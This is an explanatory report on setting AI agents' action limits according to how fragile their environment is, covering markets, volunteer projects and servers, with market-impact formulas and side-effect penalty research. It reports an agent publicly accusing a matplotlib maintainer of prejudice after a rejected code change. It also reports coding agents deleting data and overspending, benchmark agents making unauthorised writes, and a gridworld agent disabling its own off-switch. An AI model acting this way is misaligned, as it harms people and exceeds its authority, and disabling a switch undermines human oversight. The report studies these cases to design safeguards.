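# Scaling AI agents' action limits to the fragility of markets, communities and shared resources

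## Why the same action can be harmless in one place and damaging in another

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as placing orders, sending messages or calling a service, with little or no human approval of each step. Its deployer is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. The agent's actions affect an environment, which can be a market, a community such as a wiki or an open-source software project, or a shared resource such as a web server. The environment operator is whoever runs that environment, such as an exchange, a project's maintainers or a website's owner.

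Environments differ in how much activity they can absorb. An order for 10,000 dollars' worth of shares in one of the world's largest companies has no noticeable effect on the price, but the same order in a company whose shares trade a few times a day may move the price by several per cent. Twenty messages an hour go unnoticed in a forum with a million members but overwhelm a mailing list with twelve. Deployers nevertheless tend to give an agent fixed limits, such as a number of dollars a day or messages an hour, wherever it acts. They could instead set limits according to how easily the agent can disturb its environment. Few people have written such rules for AI agents, and much of the relevant evidence comes from financial markets, online lending, wikis, open-source projects and web servers.

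### What agents can do

An agent can do only what its tools allow. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools analyse data. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by sending an email, transferring cryptocurrency, placing a trade, editing a file or clicking through a website. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of MCP servers (small programs that each bundle several tools) able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Even a perception tool can burden a web server, because each request to read a page uses some of the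 server's capacity.

These figures show what agents could do rather than how often they do it, because downloads count installations. Stein could also match only a fifth of the servers to download data. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the server downloads. Still, general-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose downloads came with the ability to act. A tool built for one exchange operates in one environment, whose size the deployer can look up. But an agent with a browser can move from a national tax office's website to a volunteer-run archive within minutes, and a cap on requests per hour applies equally to both.

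Trading agents have reached ordinary investors. The American brokerage Robinhood opened share trading to its customers' own agents in May 2026. Robinhood (2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had taken up the offer by late September. The company then announced its own agents inside the app. According to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models to run them.

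Stein describes how agents might harm the places they act in. They could flood government websites or emergency phone lines designed for human callers, make encyclopedias less diverse by editing them at scale, or drain banks through simultaneous withdrawals. Stein calls these risks mostly theoretical so far, but smaller cases exist. Willison (2026) describes one from matplotlib, a Python charting library. An agent submitted a minor code change, the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. A large company could have passed such a complaint to its press office, but matplotlib is a volunteer project, so the complaint fell on Shambaugh personally. Almost any cap on the number of actions would have allowed one submission and one blog post.

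### Limits, sensitivity and fragility

A fixed limit is a cap in absolute units, such as 1,000 dollars a day or 20 messages an hour, that stays the same in every environment. A scaled limit is a cap computed from a measurement of the environment. In markets, that measurement is often trading volume. A trader's participation rate is their share of all trading volume in a given period, so capping an agent's participation rate at 1% is a scaled limit. Stein suggests that financial authorities monitor a related measure, AI agents' actions as a share of all transactions, but does not propose it as a cap.

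How well a cap on an agent's actions protects an environment depends on the environment's sensitivity and recovery. Sensitivity is how much the environment changes per unit of action. Recovery is how quickly and completely it returns to its earlier state once the action stops. A fragile environment is highly sensitive and recovers slowly or incompletely. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Market | Community | Shared resource |
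|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The agent may buy 1,000 dollars of any share per day. | The agent may post 20 messages an hour in any forum. | The agent may send 10 requests a second to any website. |
| Scaled limit | The agent may trade 1% of a share's daily volume. | The agent may post one message for every 50 that members post. | The agent may use 1% of a server's spare capacity. |
| Sensitivity | A 10,000-dollar order moves the price by 3%. | Ten submissions a day double the maintainers' workload. | Fifty requests a second double the time a page takes to load. |
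| Recovery | The price returns to its old level within an hour. | Maintainers clear the backlog in a week. | Pages load normally a minute after the requests stop. |
| Fragility | A small sale halves the price, and buyers stay away for months. | A few dozen bad edits drive off the only two active editors for good. | A short burst crashes a server that its owner must repair by hand. |

An environment can be sensitive to disturbance without being fragile. A small website may slow down under a burst of requests every night and work normally again each morning. A brief disturbance may be tolerable for that website but not for a project whose volunteers leave and do not come back.

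### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 an agent's mistake showed how sensitive one market was. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* recounts that Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, had given an experimental agent named Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000 and the goal of turning it into a million. Strangers soon created a token in the agent's name, LOBSTAR, and assigned about 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet. The agent began giving tokens, a few hundred dollars' worth at a time, to people who begged for money online. On February 22 one of them asked for 4 SOL (Solana's currency), worth roughly $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of about 52 million LOBSTAR tokens.

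Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, traced the error to a session crash caused by a tool name longer than 200 characters. The replacement session had no record of the earlier gift of tokens. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked the wallet's balance only afterwards, and sent the whole balance, mistaking it for the new purchase. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported an X user's rival theory that the agent should have sent 52,439 tokens but misread a number format and sent a thousand times as many.

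News outlets disagree about what the tokens were worth. ForkLog and Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* both give about 250,000 dollars at the time of the transfer and more than 400,000 later. SolanaFloor gives 441,000 at the time of the transfer. The price was moving fast, so the figures may differ because each outlet took it at a different moment. The outlets agree that the recipient got about 40,000 dollars for the tokens, after selling all of them within about fifteen minutes.

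One lesson of the case is that the agent had no effective cap on transfers. Pash lists the wallet, trading access and social media account he gave it but mentions no cap, and SolanaFloor reports that he cared less about guardrails than about giving the agent desires and autonomy. Whichever explanation of the error is right, a fixed limit of 500 dollars per transfer would have stopped the mistaken transfer, provided the amount was valued correctly. The 50,000-dollar deposit did not limit the loss, because strangers had put a more valuable holding into the same wallet.

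The other lesson is that paper value is a poor guide to what a market can absorb. Paper value is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, which assumes that every token can be sold at that price. Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. LOBSTAR had little liquidity, so it was a thin market, where even small orders move the price. The price change that an order causes is called its price impact. The recipient's sale pushed the price down as it proceeded and brought in only 9% to 16% of the tokens' paper value, depending on the estimate used. HodlFM, another cryptocurrency news site, put the market value of all LOBSTAR tokens at around 600,000 dollars after the sale. If 5% of the supply had been worth 250,000 to 441,000 dollars before the sale, the whole supply had been worth roughly 5 to 9 million. On these figures, selling 5% of the tokens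 cut the price by about 90%.

That is extreme sensitivity but not clear evidence of fragility. Pash writes that the token's market value passed its earlier level within an hour. Publicity about the blunder seems to have driven the rebound, so one may not follow the next mistake. Holders who sold at the bottom did not recover their loss.

The episode also shows how daily trading volume can mislead. SolanaFloor reports about $42 million of LOBSTAR trading within 24 hours. A holding worth $441,000 is only about 1% of that total, which looks like a modest participation rate. Much of that trading probably came with the surge of attention after the transfer. It did not help the market absorb the recipient's sales during the fifteen minutes when they took place.

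Some observers suspect that the transfer was a stunt to promote the token. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, quotes one who pointed out that the recipient sold quickly and then moved the money to a wallet that already held $50,000. HodlFM noted that the claim has not been publicly confirmed. If Pash did stage the transfer, the case is weak evidence about how agents go wrong, but it is still useful evidence about thin markets, because the sale and its proceeds appear in public blockchain data.

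### Protecting the deployer and protecting the environment

Companies that sell wallets and accounts for agents offer caps, mostly as fixed sums. Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged currency USDC, lets a deployer cap an agent's transfers per transaction, day, week and month, and applies a default of 100 USDC a month if the deployer sets no cap. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* offers caps per session and per transaction. In a related set of payment tools, Coinbase also prevents the agent from changing its caps or sending money to arbitrary addresses, which would have prevented Lobstar Wilde's gifts. Robinhood (2026) confines a trading agent to the money the customer deposits in a separate account, and a shopping agent to a spending limit the customer chooses. Limits on the number of steps are also common. Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% restricted their agents, typically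 to ten steps or fewer before a human intervenes.

The spending caps are sold as a way to protect the deployer's money. Coinbase advertises "Budget-constrained agents", and HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a repost of an Amazon text, describes the danger as "runaway spend". That is a sensible aim, but none of the caps depends on market volume, community size or server load. Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise or monitor the agents that customers connect.

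A limit on the deployer's losses protects the environment only by accident. Sometimes the accident is a happy one: with 100 dollars a month to spend, an agent will trouble very few markets. But many actions cost the deployer next to nothing. An agent can post to a wiki or fetch pages from a museum's server all night without touching its budget, while volunteers and the museum bear the cost. The choice of unit matters as well. Circle's transfer limits count USDC and its euro counterpart, EURC, so a transfer of some other token does not count towards them, however large a part of that token's supply it moves. (Circle's separate lists of approved contracts can restrict such transfers.)

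The caps also apply to each deployer separately. Suppose that 1,500 people, 1 percent of the customers who had taken up Robinhood's service by September, each had an agent buy 1,000 dollars of shares in the same small company on the same morning. Each person would stay within their own deposit, but together their agents would buy 1.5 million dollars of the company's shares.

In the Lobstar Wilde case, Pash lost tokens that strangers had given to his agent, while the other holders of LOBSTAR, who had no say in the agent's limits, saw the price collapse. The recipient's sale caused the collapse, not the agent's transfer. A cap meant to protect the deployer can be based on how much the deployer can afford to lose, but one meant to protect the environment has to be calculated from a tolerance, the largest change in the environment that the agent may cause.

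### The steps in setting a scaled limit

To work back to that amount, the deployer or the environment operator first decides whether the limit should depend on the environment at all, since a fixed limit is simpler and may be good enough, and then chooses the tolerance. The next step is to measure the environment. For a market, this means estimating price impact, which by a common rule of thumb grows with the square root of the order's size. For a community, it means finding out how much extra work the members can absorb, and for a shared resource, how much spare capacity it has. The tolerance and the measurement together determine the limit. For example, if each 1,000 dollars of orders moved a price by 0.1% and the tolerance were 0.5%, the limit would be 5,000 dollars.

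When several agents act in the same environment, somebody has to divide the limit among them. Measurements go out of date, sometimes within minutes, so the limit also needs a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically slows or halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The limit must be enforced outside the agent's reasoning, such as by a payment cap or a sandbox (a technical boundary that restricts what the agent can reach or change). Somebody also has to decide what the agent should do with a half-finished task when it reaches the limit.

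## Deciding whether to scale the limit and how much change to allow

If a deployer limits an agent to 10 requests a second, the agent can use a thousandth of the capacity of a website that serves up to 10,000 requests a second, and half the capacity of one that serves up to 20. A scaled limit would let it use the same share of both. A deployer who sets one fixed limit for every website must either make it low enough for the smallest, which leaves the agent nearly useless on the large ones, or accept that the agent will sometimes take a small site down.

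The people who run or use the small website did not choose the agent's limit and usually gain nothing from its work. Economists call harm to them an externality, meaning a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. The other holders of LOBSTAR bore such a cost when its price collapsed. In a small environment, a few people bear all of a disturbance that a large one would spread over many.

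There is little direct evidence from AI agents, but one result suggests the same conclusion. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied groups of language-model agents competing for a resource of limited capacity, such as charging slots or network bandwidth. The agents knew neither the capacity nor the number of rivals. When the resource was scarce, greater model diversity and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) increased dangerous overload. Whether more sophisticated agents helped or harmed depended on the ratio of capacity to population, which a deployer can know in advance. The result concerns the agents' sophistication rather than caps on their actions, but it suggests that examining an agent alone is not enough to judge it safe.

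### Objections to scaling

In a very large environment, a scaled limit permits very large actions. If $10 billion of a company's shares trade in a day, a participation rate of 1% lets an agent trade $100 million. The price may hardly move, but a faulty agent could still ruin its deployer, and the losses could spread to lenders and to other markets that nobody had measured. The limit should therefore be the lower of the scaled limit and an absolute ceiling. The ceiling also gives some protection if a measurement is wrong by a factor of a thousand. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) uses the same structure in a theoretical scheme for governing agents, where support from affected people can raise an agent's computing budget, but only up to a ceiling that outside safety evaluations set.

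A scaled limit costs more than a fixed one because somebody has to estimate the environment's sensitivity and repeat the work when conditions change. The estimate is likely to be least accurate where it matters most, because a share that trades a few times a day or a wiki with five editors produces little data. An old estimate can also do harm. For example, a cap based on LOBSTAR's trading volume on its busiest day would be far too loose on a quiet one. These problems justify scaling coarsely rather than not at all. A deployer can sort environments into a few size classes, give each class a fixed limit, and put any unmeasured environment into the smallest class.

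Tight caps may keep useful agents out of small places that need help. A project with one overworked maintainer may gain more from a bug-fixing agent than a project with fifty paid engineers, yet a cap of one submission for every 50 from members might let the agent contribute only once a year. The environment operator can solve this by raising the cap, so the default can be low. Maintainers who want twenty fixes a week can ask for them, and those who want none do not have to turn agents away one by one.

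Markets raise a harder problem, because moving a price can be legitimate. If an agent works out from public filings that a company is worth less than its share price implies, its selling pushes the price towards a better estimate, and later buyers benefit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. A falling price doesn't meet that standard, because it hurts shareholders, but the example still shows that allowing no price change at all would be a mistake. This reasoning applies only to trades that carry information. The person who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them because they had arrived by accident, which revealed little about what the token was worth. Since nobody can reliably tell an informed order from a mistaken one when it arrives, a cap has to treat them alike. The informed agent then has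 to spread its trades over several days, which is a real drawback but a smaller one than a crash.

### Harm that no volume cap prevents

A cap on volume works when harm grows with volume, but some harm comes from a single act. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of incidents that users of coding agents reported, links much of the data loss to destructive deletion. It also counts 48 incidents of financial loss, mostly from agents that set up more computing resources than the job needed. A spending cap would limit that overspending but would not prevent a deletion, which can take one command.

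In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, by whether somebody can undo them. R0 covers calls that only read. R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, somebody has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R2 permits a limited difference that the person in charge accepts. R4, the most severe class, includes any call meant to deliver content to outsiders, because readers can remember a message after it is deleted.

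Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 that do more than read, they placed 115 (57%) in R4, the category for irreversible tools. The true share may be higher, because the ratings are drafts and Sufi's review of 148 of them, done mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, left 75 unchanged and made 67 more severe. Undoing an action can also do damage, as when restoring a file from a saved copy erases a colleague's later work.

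Trades are hard to undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a recovery system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, classes completed financial settlements as irreversible. It puts a mistaken notification in a middle class, because the agent can send a correction. An agent that has sold shares can buy them back, but at a different price, and it cannot restore the money that somebody else lost by selling in the meantime. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1. The ratio depends on the agent's tools, so a deployer can know it before the agent starts.

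Scaled limits suit harm that builds up, such as a lengthening queue or a falling price. An irreversible act needs a separate safeguard, such as human approval, even if the act is small and the environment is large.

### Defining the change that an agent causes

A tolerance of 0.5% on a price can't be applied until someone decides how much of a price change the agent caused. If an agent sells shares on a day when the whole market drops, most of the fall may have nothing to do with the agent. Its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and the latter can't be observed. Reinforcement learning researchers call this imagined alternative a baseline. Between 2016 and 2019 they tried several, mostly in gridworlds, which are toy environments made of squares. They were designing penalties within an agent's goal rather than external caps, and these gridworlds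 contained no markets or online communities.

Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it is in the way. A designer cannot list every object the robot should leave alone, so they suggested penalising change in general or giving the robot a limited "budget" of impact, which is close to a tolerance. The simplest penalty is the distance between the present state of the world and its state when the robot started. They rejected this penalty because the robot would resist every change, including changes that people make. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) later produced this behaviour in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, using a gridworld with a sushi conveyor belt. The agent's task was to reach a goal square. With two of the three distance measures they tried, an agent penalised for differences from the starting state also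 took a dish off the belt, which stopped a customer from eating it.

Amodei and colleagues also considered comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This excludes changes that would have happened anyway. But doing nothing can cause harm, for example if a robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. The amount of change measured also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

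Krakovna and colleagues, at DeepMind, measured change by the possibilities it removes. Their measure, relative reachability, is:

d(sₜ; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, sₜ is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. R(x; s) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the agent can get from x to s in fewer steps. The penalty d is the average loss of reachability across all states s compared with the baseline, with any gain counted as zero. The agent's reward falls by β × d, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

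Relative reachability distinguishes large damage from small. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. In one gridworld, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal. It pushed the box permanently into a corner under the cruder measure, but took a slightly longer route that left the box movable under relative reachability.

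The choice of baseline still caused problems. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Krakovna and colleagues measured deviation from a world in which the agent had never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior they call offsetting.

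Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoided offsetting with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. A rescued vase then counts as a change only once. Their method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the task reward R with:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

Here a is the action, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ is the reward that the agent could still collect if it pursued some other goal i. The penalty is large when an action greatly raises or lowers the agent's ability to pursue many other goals. These goals can be random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

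A version that used a perfect model of the environment to look several steps ahead passed all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworld tests, while an agent with no penalty passed two. A version without the model failed a test in which the agent should let itself be switched off. It disabled the switch because most of the effect came after the single step that the formula covers. When the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because finishing ended the episode, which removed every other option and incurred the full penalty. A cap can similarly be too tight if completing even an ordinary task would exceed it.

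Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of the stepwise baseline and named two remaining problems. First, exact relative reachability requires a calculation for every pair of states, which is impractical beyond gridworlds. Second, the baseline of doing nothing can be disastrous. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so compared with that baseline, spilling coffee in the car counts as no harm.

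All three baselines have counterparts in a market, with similar faults. The examples in the table are invented.

| Baseline | What the deployer compares the price with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The price when the agent began trading | The agent takes the blame for a fall that bad news caused, and can shrink its measured effect by trading against the news. |
| Inaction | The price if the agent had never traded | An agent that has bought shares can shrink its measured effect by selling them again, which disturbs the market twice. |
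| Stepwise inaction | The price if the agent had not placed its latest order | An order looks harmless if other traders react to it an hour later. |

The stepwise baseline is probably the best basis for a limit, if the deployer adds up the agent's effects over a day or a week and watches long enough to catch delayed reactions. If the deployer doesn't add up the effects, an agent could move a price a long way through many orders that each look negligible.

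### Later work on side effects

Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but adjusts its weight automatically to hold the rate of bad outcomes near a level the user chooses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the choice of baseline. It reduces each action's expected benefit by a penalty proportional to the rate of harm compared with a reference action, which the designer can specify in advance or take from an existing policy. The reference for surgery, for instance, might be a less invasive treatment.

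*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures collateral damage by language-model agents against a list of permissions instead of an imagined alternative. It counts any write the user did not authorise, where a write is a change such as sending an email or cancelling a meeting. Eleven models each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. They made unauthorised writes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

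The rate varied with the agent's surroundings. It was 9.4% when the item stood alone, 11.0% when outsiders were within reach, 21.0% when related records existed in other tools, and 22.1% when the item belonged to a thread or series. This is some evidence that limits on AI agents should depend on the environment, although what mattered was how closely items were connected, not how many there were. The benchmark does not measure how serious each write was. A user's permission also does not amount to consent from the people affected, since a user can authorise a thousand emails to strangers.

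*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. An agent with no further use for a small token loses few options by crashing its price. The paper instead makes acceptability to the affected party a constraint on how the agent pursues its goal. A cap is also a constraint, so the agent's potential gain can't raise it, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty.

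### Performative power

A measure called performative power looks directly at the effect on other people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, designed it to help competition authorities judge digital platforms, so applying it to AI agents is an extension of their work. They define it as:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the population of participants and F is the set of actions open to the firm. For each participant u, z(u) is that person's current data, such as hours spent watching a type of video, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f. For each action, the formula averages the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u) over the population. It then takes the largest of these averages (the supremum, or "sup"). An investigator can use this measure without defining the market or knowing the firm's aims.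 Measuring the effect of any one action gives a lower bound, because the firm's most powerful action must have at least that much effect.

In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, a monopoly can have great performative power, while competition and outside options reduce it. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none. The same reasoning suggests allowing an agent to change a forum less if its members have nowhere else to go than if they have many alternatives.

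An average can hide concentrated harm. If an agent doubles the workload of a project's only maintainer and doesn't affect its 1,000 users, the average effect across all of them is small. Hardt and colleagues leave the choice of population open, so a deployer can measure the effect on maintainers separately, and should do so in small communities.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested the idea on search engines. Their question came from a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results during everyday use, covering about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than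 half. When the researchers combined the lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss averaged 66%. The effect on Bing looked larger, but the estimate was less precise because the participants made few Bing searches.

Randomisation deals with the baseline problem, because the searches that the extension left alone show what would have happened otherwise. A deployer could do something similar by having an agent hold back a random half of its planned posts or orders and comparing the results. But this method works best in large environments, which need the least protection. It requires a lot of data, and a wiki with two active editors will never supply 57,000 observations. Testing a potentially harmful action on a fragile community is also hard to justify.

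### Choosing the tolerance

Ordinary variation is a reasonable starting point for setting the tolerance. If a share's price usually moves by 2% in a day, a change of 0.2% is small compared with what its holders already live with. An environment that recovers slowly needs a lower tolerance, and the deployer should apply it to the accumulated change. If an agent adds an hour of work a week for a maintainer who has only half an hour to spare, each week's change is small, but the backlog grows for as long as the agent keeps working. If the environment can fail suddenly, as a server does when it runs out of memory, the deployer should set the tolerance as a minimum distance from the point of failure, not as a percentage of normal activity.

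The deployer is well placed to set the limit, since it knows what the agent will do and can act today. But it may set the limit too loosely, because it bears the burden of a tight limit while other people bear most of the harm from a loose one. Competition also makes restraint harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that share an allowance of calls to an online service. An agent that holds back soon loses out to agents that do not, so the paper concludes that a shared governance framework must enforce the controls.

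The environment operator can see the combined effect of all agents and often already sets rules for human members. But its interests may differ from those of its members. For example, an exchange that earns fees on trading volume has a reason to set loose limits. A volunteer project may also have nobody free to take the measurements needed to set a limit.

Chandra and colleagues would let the affected people decide. People contribute units of a governance currency either to keep an agent running or to halt it. Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so the number of contributors matters as well as the amounts. If five supporters contribute 4 units each, the square roots add up to 10 and the score is 100. A single opponent who contributes 36 units produces a score of only 36, so the agent keeps running even though the opponent contributed more than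 all the supporters together, 36 units to their 20. Starting an agent requires a larger margin of support than keeping it running.

The scheme is untested theory. It assumes someone can verify that each participant is a distinct person, and Chandra and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who govern it. They exclude irreversible and catastrophic harm, which the outside safety ceiling must cover. The weighting is also a problem for small communities, where few people may bear the harm. A thousand users who each gain a little from an agent could easily outvote the one maintainer who has to respond to the agent.

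A regulator can bind both deployers and operators, but it cannot choose a tolerance for every mailing list. Chandra and colleagues suggest that regulators might require schemes like theirs for high-impact agents, and that cooperatives and similar bodies might adopt them voluntarily. A sensible division would have the environment operator set the tolerance after consulting the people who do the work there, and the regulator set absolute ceilings in markets where losses could spread. The deployer could choose a lower tolerance but not a higher one. If the operator has set no tolerance, the deployer should start with the fixed limit for the smallest size class and raise it only when the operator agrees.

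## Measuring how far an order moves a market

If an exchange sets a tolerance of 0.5% on a share's price, the deployer still has to find out how large an order would move the price that much. That depends on the market's sensitivity, which for a single order is called price impact. Large investors have paid for research on price impact for decades because their own buying raises the price they pay. The research covers human traders and conventional trading programs, not AI agents specifically. But an exchange matches an agent's order the same way as anyone else's, so the results should carry over to agents trading in similar markets.

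### The order book

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The highest price a buyer offers is the best bid, the lowest price a seller offers is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Researchers usually measure an order's impact on the mid-price, which is halfway between the best bid and the best ask. When a trader wants to buy at once, the exchange matches the order with the cheapest sell offers first and then moves to higher-priced ones.

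Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at $10.00, 200 at $10.05 and 300 at $10.20. An agent that buys 400 shares at once takes all of the first two offers and a third of the last. It pays $4,030, and the best ask rises by 2%, from $10.00 to $10.20. If sellers had been offering 10,000 shares at $10.00, the same order would not have moved the best ask. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) defines a thin order book as one with relatively few outstanding orders, so that a few trades can move the price substantially.

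An agent can read the order book before it trades and calculate the immediate effect of its order. This works for a small order that the exchange fills at once, but less well for a large one that takes hours, because traders cancel their offers and new sellers appear as the price rises. *The Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Bouchaud, 2024) describes a theory of "latent" liquidity, meaning amounts that people intend to trade but have not yet entered in the book. For larger orders, researchers therefore look for a rule that relates an order's size to the price change that usually follows.

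### Kyle's linear model

The economist Albert Kyle published the classic theory in 1985. One trader in his model knows what an asset is really worth. Other people, called noise traders, buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker, a dealer who trades with everyone, sees only the net total of all orders and sets the price at the best estimate of the asset's value. Heavy buying might come from the informed trader, so the market maker responds to it by raising the price:

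ΔP = λ × (net amount bought), where λ = √Σ₀ / (2σᵤ)

ΔP is the change in price, Σ₀ is the variance of the asset's value as the market maker sees it before trading, and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' combined orders. The slope λ is called Kyle's lambda. To derive it, suppose the informed trader knows the value is v while the price is p₀. Buying x units brings a profit of (v − p₀ − λx) × x, which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The market maker anticipates this choice of x, and only one value of λ makes the price correct on average.

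A market is therefore more sensitive when its participants know less about the asset's value, and less sensitive when there is a lot of noise trading that could mask an informed order. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016) express the second point through market depth, the inverse of λ. Depth is proportional to the standard deviation of order imbalances, but nobody can observe those imbalances directly.

Impact in Kyle's model is linear, so an order ten times as large moves the price ten times as far. This makes calculations easy, but the measured impact of large orders rises steeply at first and then more slowly. A deployer who measures large orders and scales down linearly can dangerously underestimate the impact of small ones. If a 100,000-dollar order moves a price by 1%, a linear rule implies that a 1,000-dollar order moves it by 0.01%, while the rule that fits the data better gives 0.1%.

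### The square-root law

That better rule is the square-root law:

I = c × σ × √(Q/V)

I is the price impact as a fraction of the price. σ is the daily volatility, the typical size of the price's movement in a day. Q is the size of the whole order, V is the market's daily volume in the same units, and c is a constant that researchers estimate from data. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far.

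Q has to include every part of a split order. Large investors usually divide a big order into many small "child" orders and send these over hours or days. Researchers call the whole a metaorder. According to Bouchaud, its impact depends very little on the number of parts or the time they take, provided that the participation rate (the order's share of market volume while it is being filled) is not too large. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of equal size with participation rates of 0.1% and 1%. The second finishes ten times sooner, but both have essentially the same impact.

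An agent therefore can't make a large order harmless by cutting it into pieces. A deployer who checks each piece separately will also underestimate the total impact. If an agent splits an order into 100 equal parts, the formula gives each part alone a tenth of the impact of the whole order.

### Evidence from Tokyo and from Apple shares

The law is hard to test because public trading data is anonymous, so researchers can't see which small orders are parts of the same large order. Sato and Kanazawa solved this with Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify the account behind each order, covering all liquid stocks over eight years. They estimated the exponent from the data instead of assuming the square root's 0.5. Across 2,299 stock samples, the mean exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071, and the mean of c was about 0.84.

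They also analysed 1,293 traders individually and again found an exponent of one half, within statistical error. This suggests that impact depends more on how much somebody trades than on who they are, which matters for agents. The survey's results also counted against two theories that tie the exponent to other features of a market, such as the distribution of order sizes. Bouchaud points out that those features differ considerably between stocks while the exponent stays close to one half.

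Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on Apple shares using only anonymous data. He divided each trading day into 30-second intervals and noted whether buyers or sellers dominated each one. He treated an unbroken run of intervals dominated by the same side as a single order if it lasted at least a minute and was large enough. The first 20 days of data yielded 1,012 such runs. The estimated exponent was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66, which rules out a linear law (an exponent of 1) but not other exponents near 0.50.

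The constant c was 0.69. Vasaikar also gives a corrected value of 0.34, because a run mixes several people's trades and so overstates the size of any one person's order. The method also cannot separate the effect of the orders from the effect of news, since good news about Apple can make many people buy at once and raise the price by itself. Because the study covers only one very liquid stock, it adds a little support to the Tokyo result but no information about thin markets.

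### Why impact follows a square root

In Kyle's model, prices respond to orders because orders may carry information. A mechanical explanation instead attributes impact to the trading itself, because a buyer has to find enough sellers whatever the reason for buying. In 2025 Guillaume Maitrier, a student of Bouchaud, and colleagues tested this with Tokyo data. They shuffled the traders' identities to build artificial metaorders from trades that different people had made. These metaorders followed the same square-root law, even though nobody had planned them and no single trader's information lay behind them.

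If the mechanical explanation is right, a mistaken order moves the price about as far as a well-informed one. A deployer could then use the same formula whether an agent has misread a balance or studied a company's accounts.

Researchers still debate why the square-root law holds. In 2026 Julius Bonart proposed that it follows from the unpredictability of prices. If one trader's orders moved the price in a predictable way, others would profit from the pattern until it disappeared. The trader's impact must therefore build up like a random walk, whose typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bouchaud and colleagues at the investment firm Capital Fund Management object that the market would have to recognise one trader's orders among everyone else's. They calculate that an order making up 1% of trading could stay statistically undetectable for around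 a million trades.

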